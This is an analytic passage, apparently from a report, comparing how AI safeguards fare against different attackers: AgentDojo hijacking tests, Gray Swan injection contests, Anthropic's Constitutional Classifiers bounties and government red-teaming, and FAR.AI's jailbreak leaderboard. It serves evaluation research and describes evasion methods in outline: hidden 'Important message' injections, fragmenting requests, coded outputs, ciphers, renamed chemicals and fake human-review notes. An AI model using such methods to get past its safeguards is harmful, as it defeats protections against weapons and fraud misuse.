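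Attempts can also be near-copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received the same text 100 times with its randomness switched off, so the 100 attempts amounted to little more than one. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than they would with independent attempts, as the contests in Section 6 showed.

An attacker can realistically make hundreds of attempts on an open model running on their own computer, but this is harder against a commercial service that watches for abuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

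The attacker also has to recognise the one good answer among a hundred. That is easy when the answer is a program that either runs or doesn't, but hard when it is a recipe the attacker doesn't understand. An attacker who can't tell which answer is good needs a method that works nearly every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures this reliability by counting a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, which has probability p^k if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. An attack that works 90% of the time would succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

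### Would anyone attack this way?

Even a correctly measured success rate may be for an attack that nobody would carry out. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing real situation where those rules would apply. In a 2022 paper by researchers from industry and universities, Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

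*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out, for example, that outsiders can't see the gradients of a network intrusion detector and usually can't query it, so simple blind changes are a more practical way to evade it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to attack those systems that way.

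One reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. Another is that attacks which need expertise today are often automated later. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Expert attackers had devised most of their 28 jailbreaks, but the strongest was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that needs no access to the model's inner workings. It got at least 92% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Attacks can also get easier without automation, as when people learned to play the ring attack on KataGo unaided.

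These cases show that a difficult attack can become easy, but they don't show how often. The objection is strongest for systems that outsiders can neither copy nor query, and weakest for open models and public chatbots, which attackers can practise on.

### How much of the gap this explains

Grading errors have the largest relative effect on low attack success rates. If a grader wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will score 10%, so a reported rate of 10% could consist entirely of errors. A reported rate of 90% on single attempts could consist entirely of errors only if the grader wrongly flagged most harmless answers. But if the attacker made many attempts per request and counted a success whenever the grader flagged any of them, a 10% error rate could produce a reported rate of 90% from errors alone.

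Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand when they re-tested the language model defences in Section 6, so grading errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap between their results and the designers'.

In tests on image classifiers, simulated robots and Go programs, a label, a total reward or a game score determines whether an attack worked, so nobody has to judge an answer. Attackers can bias these results only by choosing an unrealistic threat model. The least reliable figures are jailbreak rates from 2023 and early 2024 that were measured by searching for refusal phrases, and later rates that combine many attempts with a grader nobody has checked against human judgments.

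## Hijacked AI agents: the same model under a new set of attacks

Outsiders who re-test a system often change more than the attacks, because they may have to rebuild the defence, train a new agent or use a different grader. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test that came closer to a controlled comparison. The testers wrote new attacks but kept the same model and simulated workplace. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one.

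### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

The institute ran its test in AgentDojo, where outsiders later broke many of the defences in Section 6. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave *AgentDojo* four environments, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which produced 629 test cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
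|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (chat channels, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, cars) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |

In one Banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. An ordinary program then checks whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

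They supplied four wordings for the injected text. The most effective, called "Important message", tells the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it worked 47.7% of the time when it addressed the user and the model by their correct names, 45.8% when it used no names, and about 23% when it got either name wrong. A tester who reuses an attack written for one model and forgets to change the name could therefore roughly halve its success rate against the next model, making that model look more robust than it is.

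None of the four wordings was written for a particular model. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks. It has since grown to more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

### From 11% to 81%

The US institute tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. It worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on a random selection of Workspace's user tasks. The 81% is the success rate they then measured on other Workspace tasks that they had set aside.

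Setting some tasks aside for testing guards against attacks that work only on the examples used to write them. CAISI mentions setting aside user tasks but not the attacker's goals, so the attacks could still have been tuned to the goals in Workspace. But they also succeeded in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment an agent works in.

The attacks behind the 11% came from the benchmark, not from Anthropic, so the result doesn't show a developer picking easy tests for its own model. It shows that a good score against public, general-purpose attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks written specifically for it. The October version resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, and a reader who saw only those results would have concluded that the problem was nearly under control.

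The institute also fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added three more serious types of goal: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user had a meeting with. The agent often complied with all three.

The institute looked more closely at five goals, on which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through leaking a login code, to copying and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom, so the success rates for separate goals are more useful. The agent often ran a malicious script, which can enable many other attacks, but it seldom finished stealing files.

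Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of succeeding, the formula in Section 7 would give almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

In the government test, one small team wrote attacks against one model. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, has since run public contests in which hundreds or thousands of people attack many models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest from March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one.

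| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In spring 2025, participants attacked agents that each had simulated tools and a policy to follow. They could write to an agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. They tried to make it leak private information, adopt a goal that conflicted with its guidelines, produce prohibited content such as scams, or take a prohibited action. In one scenario, a shopping agent had information showing that its user was 14, and participants had to get it to buy a gun. An automated judge decided each case first, and human experts from the government institutes handled appeals.

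Participants broke every model on every type of behaviour they tested. Hidden instructions worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

The contest's success rate depends on how it is calculated. Zou and colleagues give an overall figure of 12.7%, and they define success rates as a share of user sessions. Dividing successes by attempts gives a lower figure, about 3.4%, presumably because a session can contain many attempts. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou counted one violation for every 25 chats, or 4%.

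Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One attack template worked for 58% of the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the attacker only had to swap in a new request each time.

Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART), taking up to five for each pair of model and behaviour, and ran them against 19 models. A single attack per behaviour succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. These rates are higher than in the contest because every attack in the benchmark had already beaten some model, in some cases the one being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini also failed, though they had not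 been in the contest and so none of the attacks had been selected for beating them.

### Attacks that had to stay hidden

Later rounds concentrated on instructions hidden in outside material. Gray Swan held them in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The late-2025 contest, which is in the table, added a rule that the agent's final answer must not reveal the attack, since most users read only that answer.

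The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open Chinese model, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

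To prevent misuse, the researchers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. The public set is therefore a poor test of closed models, because a developer who used it to test a closed model from the contest would report perfect robustness.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the competition offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios every week until November 2. Participants could use AI agents if a person was in charge of each one. According to Reflection, the targets were production agents, meaning models inside the software that customers use. Gray Swan's next contest ran from November 16 to 27 and covered 24 models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*,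 attack success rates per attempt range from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Developers' figures and outsiders' figures

Developers choose which tests to run on a new model and publish the results in documents called system cards. VentureBeat compared the cards that four developers had published by spring 2026. Anthropic used the ART benchmark, an automated attacker from Gray Swan and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI used an internal test of the connections between its model and other services. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on resisting indirect injections. Nobody can tell from that figure whether GPT-6 Sol is more robust than a Claude model unless both models face the same attacks.

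Even for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, results vary widely across several tests. The benchmark figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser figures come from Anthropic.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Who ran it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest, per attempt | Gray Swan | 0.5% |
| Public contest, scenarios broken at least once | Gray Swan | 35% |
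| Replay of successful contest attacks | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks, 1 attempt | Gray Swan | 4.7% |
| The same benchmark, 10 attempts | Gray Swan | 33.6% |
| The same benchmark, 100 attempts | Gray Swan | 63% |
| Browser test, model alone | Anthropic | 8.0% |
| Browser test, with new safeguards | Anthropic | 1.4% |

A developer's own test can be harder than a public one. Anthropic's browser test found more successful attacks on the bare model than the public contest did. Its attacker was adaptive and had 100 attempts per environment, while many contest attempts came from people still learning.

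Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain similar contrasts. For Opus 4.6, in February, hidden instructions never worked in the coding test. In computer use, where the agent operates a screen, they worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, VentureBeat reports. By July, Anthropic described prompt injection as the area of agent safety where Opus 5 had improved most. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, and that the success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

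The benchmark, which is an outside test, supports Anthropic's finding that the model improved. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. But Heaton (2026) describes in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* how Johann Rehberger, an individual researcher, then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts with a targeted attack.

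Rehberger's sample was small and used one carefully designed attack, so 60% to 80% isn't an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general. But his result shows that the 720 clean runs were evidence only about those 72 scenarios and others much like them. Hiring an outside firm didn't solve the problem, since a firm with a fixed list of scenarios can miss the same things a developer would.

Some other outsiders have reasons to report high rates. In August 2026, *ENT-IPI Bench* reported that eight leading models each failed in most of 147 simulated business scenarios. Cohen and Simon Segal published the results for Alice, an AI safety company. PromptArmor, a security company, presents the high attack success rates of its *FrontierBreach* against leading models as an advantage over other benchmarks. Scenarios that no model fails make a benchmark less interesting, and a company that sells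 protection has little reason to keep them. These results show that the models have weaknesses in business tasks, but not how common those weaknesses are.

### What a contest selects for

A contest removes one source of bias because the developer no longer writes the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests for this reason, particularly for models that already resist known static attacks. But the organisers still choose the scenarios, the rules and what to reward, and these choices affect the results.

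The rule about hidden attacks in late 2025 is an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed that check, so its reported 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 with the rule, but the ratio would be about eight without it. Concealment matters if a user would otherwise notice and undo the damage, but not if the damage is irreversible, such as money that can't be recovered.

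Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injected message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker often wouldn't. They are right that this access helped participants, but the rates average over everyone who entered, and a skilled attacker would do better than the average. Gray Swan had also asked developers to switch off any extra filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results don't show whether the finished products are more or less vulnerable.

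Prizes influence which attacks people try. In spring 2025, participants earned money for the number of models and behaviours they broke, for speed and for being first. Someone with a working template therefore gained by reusing it everywhere and had less reason to spend a week on the hardest target. In late 2025, one participant submitted 63 near-identical attacks built around the pretence that the agent was in a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, several models might have looked noticeably more robust.

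Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A falling success rate from one year to the next could therefore mean better models, weaker contestants, or both. Replaying old attacks on new models would only partly separate these explanations, because the old attacks aren't adapted to the new models.

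The developers under test also help pay for the contests. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the October 2026 competition, and Reflection entered Beam. Anthropic proposed the late-2025 contest and commented on its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and both had models in it. Claude models ranked as the most robust in that contest and in the one before. Gray Swan sensibly gave the models random false names so that participants couldn't deliberately go easy on a sponsor. False names don't protect against scenarios that happen to suit one developer's training. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their coding scenarios, where attacks succeeded least often, perhaps because the material resembled the models' safety training.

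After the contest, each participating developer received all the attacks on its own models and on the open models, which helps it fix real weaknesses. But Gray Swan drew its benchmark from the same pool of attacks, so a developer may already have some of the test items when it evaluates its next model. Gray Swan keeps its benchmarks private so that they stay out of training data, but this doesn't protect the items that developers already have. Some of the improvement reported in later system cards could therefore come from familiarity with the attacks. Only testing with new attacks that the developer hasn't seen would show how much.

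## Safety classifiers tested by their developer, the public and a government

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They have faced new attacks many times, often from people the company didn't choose. Anthropic has tested them against attacks it generated itself, invited attackers and the public, and government red-teamers have attacked them too. No invited attacker fully broke the first version in an estimated 4,720 hours of trying, but a team from the public broke another version within a week. Government testers have also found universal jailbreaks.

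### Written rules and invented examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built the filters. They started from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what Claude may and may not help with. Explaining school chemistry is on the permitted side, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side. The constitution then guided the production of training data:

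1. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model also read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks.
4. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results, mixed with ordinary harmless text.

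The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads Claude's answer as it is generated. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can add to the rules and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

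### Anthropic's test on its own attacks

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the paper, gives results for 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

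The test attacks and the training data came from similar processes. To make the test, Sharma and colleagues combined published jailbreak techniques with ciphers, translations and rewordings by a language model, and they had also used some of these methods to vary the training examples. They knew about this overlap and built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts that used only techniques missing from the training variations, including some designed to get past classifiers. The paper describes the blocked attacks as held out.

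That removes the most obvious overlap, but the same team still devised both sides. The team also used its collection of jailbreaks to set the classifiers' thresholds, choosing the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. This probably inflated the result only slightly, since there were just two thresholds to set. A bigger limitation is that these were static attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, so the 4.4% doesn't include any second tries.

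### An invited bug bounty

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. For its first bounty on the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made Claude answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

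None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions, and nine covered more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report covered more than five questions, and no attacker covered more than six across all their reports.

Even the partial successes look weaker on closer reading. Some attackers reworded a question until it seemed innocent, and others got Claude to write long answers that earned points from the automated grader without giving much dangerous information. When the researchers replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts on a model with no safety training, it gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because so many of the questions had lost their harmful meaning. Claude's ordinary safety training reduced this to about 14%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%.

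The bounty also revealed a fault that a test on stored prompts would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the apparent jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output.

This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it. A filter that blocks so much should be hard to beat, so the result is weak evidence about the robustness of a version that customers would tolerate.

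Anthropic also defined failure narrowly, counting only a universal jailbreak. This disappointed the software developer Simon Willison (2025), since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable answers at every step of a long process. If a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, it gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. The argument is reasonable for a complete beginner but weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step. Real attackers can also retry a step or switch to another jailbreak.

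### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed them all in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was a borderline case, because the attacker had to feed in parts of the final answer.

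| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Answered every question | none | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

It is tempting to conclude that the public was better at this than the invited experts, but the numbers are too small. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour of work. The chance that they find none in T hours is

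e^(−λT).

If the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, the bounty's attackers would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The estimate of 4,720 hours relies on the attackers' reports of their own time and has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

The systems differed too. Anthropic had greatly reduced refusals since the prototype, and the public probably faced the improved version. The challenge does show that a system with a 4.4% failure rate on stored prompts can fail completely within a week. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words, all familiar ideas that the attackers had adapted to this system.

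Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them and watched for people who kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but a serious attacker would not have to stop after a week.

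### The redesign and its tests

In May 2025, Anthropic opened another bounty for invited participants, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). When the bounty ended, participants moved on to Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests of the older design on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each, that got answers to all eight target questions at half the detail of an unrestricted model. The attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, or have Claude answer in a code that could be understood only with the question. The output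 classifier might then see "food flavorings" in a coded answer without being able to tell that the words stood for chemicals.

Attacks of this kind also carry a jailbreak tax (Section 7). On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that degrade the answers less.

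The main change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more computation to run, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

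The table gives the results of human red-teaming. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
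| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The final design clearly costs less, but its gain in robustness is less certain because it faced the fewest attempts. If it were no better than the older design, attackers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two classifiers in sequence, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

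A footnote in the paper may be the best evidence in this record that a result depends on who attacks. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account for the public, reports that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak for the final design. It mentions one universal jailbreak for the original classifiers, found in the public challenge, but omits the four in the paper. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87% between the January 2025 version and the new design, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The older design in the researchers' own comparison refused 0.073% of harmless requests, so most of the fall came before the redesign.

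### What government testers found

Red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, also attacked the classifiers, both before and after release. They had more help than the public did. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received unprotected versions of the models, design documents and the classifiers' live scores, which let them see how close a failed attack had come. (Such access is voluntary, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK's pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports.)

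The testers could get material completely past an early classifier by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed it. They also developed several universal jailbreaks, one of which disguised the whole exchange so well that Anthropic restructured the system instead of patching it.

The UK institute also tests other developers' models. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that its red team had recently needed about six hours to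 get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

If every system fails, the useful measure is how long each one lasts. The table combines figures from the report with figures from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the red team. Each figure is the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| What the red team compared | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
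| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different developers, on biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One system, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row shows the roughly 40-fold difference that the institute presents as a sign of progress. Safeguards on the best-protected systems clearly improved, but the figure comes from only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. If they came from different developers, part of the gap may be unrelated to the six months between them, since developers differed by a factor of ten at a single time. The attacks also differed, because the red team reused a publicly known attack in the 10-minute case and had to invent one in the other.

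The last row may matter more to readers of a developer's results. Anthropic built its classifiers for a few kinds of weapon and tested them on questions about those weapons. A model can do very well on such a test and still be jailbroken within minutes on another subject. Davies thinks this is one reason company reports and social media posts seem to describe different models.

More capable models don't seem to have better safeguards. In data from a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

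### Hours to the first failure

A pass or a fail gives little information about any of these systems. A system that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes seven hours both fail. A pass means only that nobody succeeded in the time available. By the formula above, the chance of no success in T hours is below 5% only if λT is at least 3. So the 1,736 hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's final design without finding a universal jailbreak are consistent with a rate of up to one per 580 hours, and the bounty's 4,720 hours are consistent with up to one per 1,570 hours.

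The time an attack takes also helps indicate who could carry it out. Many people will spend ten minutes on an attack, but far fewer have the skill and patience to work for a day on a new method. UK AISI expects that a novice would need much longer than its experts did.

But the hours can be counted for the successful attacker alone or for everyone who tried, and the two figures can differ enormously. The attacker who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final design took 30 hours, while all the attackers together spent 1,736. The smaller figure makes the system look easier to break than it is for a typical attacker, while the larger one includes the hours of many people who may never have had much chance of breaking it. An institute with a few experts naturally reports something like the first, and a bounty can report either. The difference between the UK's seven hours and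 the public challenge's 3,700 therefore doesn't show that the challenge had a much stronger system.

The count also depends on what the attackers had to work with and how success was defined. Live scores, design documents and a published attack that still works all shorten the search, while a stricter definition of success lengthens it. The public challenge would have ended sooner if it had stopped at the seventh question or accepted a different jailbreak for each question. Calendar time is a separate measure, because 339 people working an average of 11 hours each can get through 3,700 hours in a week.

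Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that it had automated the production of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are a less useful measure once a program does most of the work, and money may become the better unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much it costs to break them.

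### Fixes, delay and detection

Developers value these tests mainly because they lead to repairs. Anthropic patched the weakness to false review notes. After the government testers used ciphers, it also improved its detection of them. OpenAI works with the same two institutes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that both companies learned of previously unknown vulnerabilities through this work. Davies told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

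In 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and the model was offline for a time. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that the model returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases. That figure comes from a static test on one known attack, so it doesn't measure how long the next attacker would need to find a new jailbreak.

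The other argument is that a safeguard can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts, and most of them set off the classifiers. The attackers on Anthropic's final design made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. A company that monitors its traffic could notice someone making even a small fraction of that many attempts, and ban them or update the filters before they succeed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a standing bounty on its released systems, which aims in part to test whether the company's monitoring detects attacks.

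The results so far don't test this argument, though it is plausible. In the public challenge, Anthropic deliberately took no action against anyone, and neither paper reports how often monitoring would have caught a successful attacker in time. Attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts. They can also use a jailbreak that someone else has posted, in which case there is no long search to notice. Anthropic pays for reports of such posts partly for this reason.

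UK AISI makes a broader case for delay, because it expects that other developers will eventually reproduce any dangerous ability cheaply and that some of them won't safeguard it. Until then, strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is shorter when anyone can download a model, because users can remove its refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer can't recall the copies to patch them. The institute's report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. At that gap, a classifier on a closed model can't restrict access to an ability for much longer than eight months, because open models will have it by then.

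## An independent leaderboard built from a fixed list of jailbreak techniques

Expert hours are hard to compare across developers because the attackers, questions and access differ between tests. In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four American companies and ranked the models by how much it cost to break them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two of them, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, earlier worked on the ring attack against KataGo (Section 5).

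The developers had no say in the attacks. But FAR.AI still had to decide which attacks to include, how to sample them and what to count as a success, and each decision affected the scores.

### A hundred million attacks from 67 techniques

A jailbreak usually combines several tricks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and sorted them by the job they do:

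- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as the missing part of a document.
- 21 augmentations add pressure or false context, such as a claim to special authority.
- 17 transforms change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into a picture.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

Every attack uses one of 23 core strategies. The tester can include or leave out each of 21 augmentations, which gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations per strategy and about 48 million in all. Each attack can also have one transform and a follow-up, which brings the total to more than 100 million variants, even excluding invalid combinations.

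FAR.AI could test only a tiny share of these. It drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Nobody's opinion about what works influenced the random draw, so its results are evidence about the whole pool. The red-teamer's set shows what a skilled attacker can do with the same parts. FAR.AI spread both sets evenly over the 23 core strategies so that the red-teamer could not just refine one favourite.

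### Choosing the requests and grading the answers

The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. A jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted most of the requests, and outside specialists reviewed the technical half. The specialists disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge.

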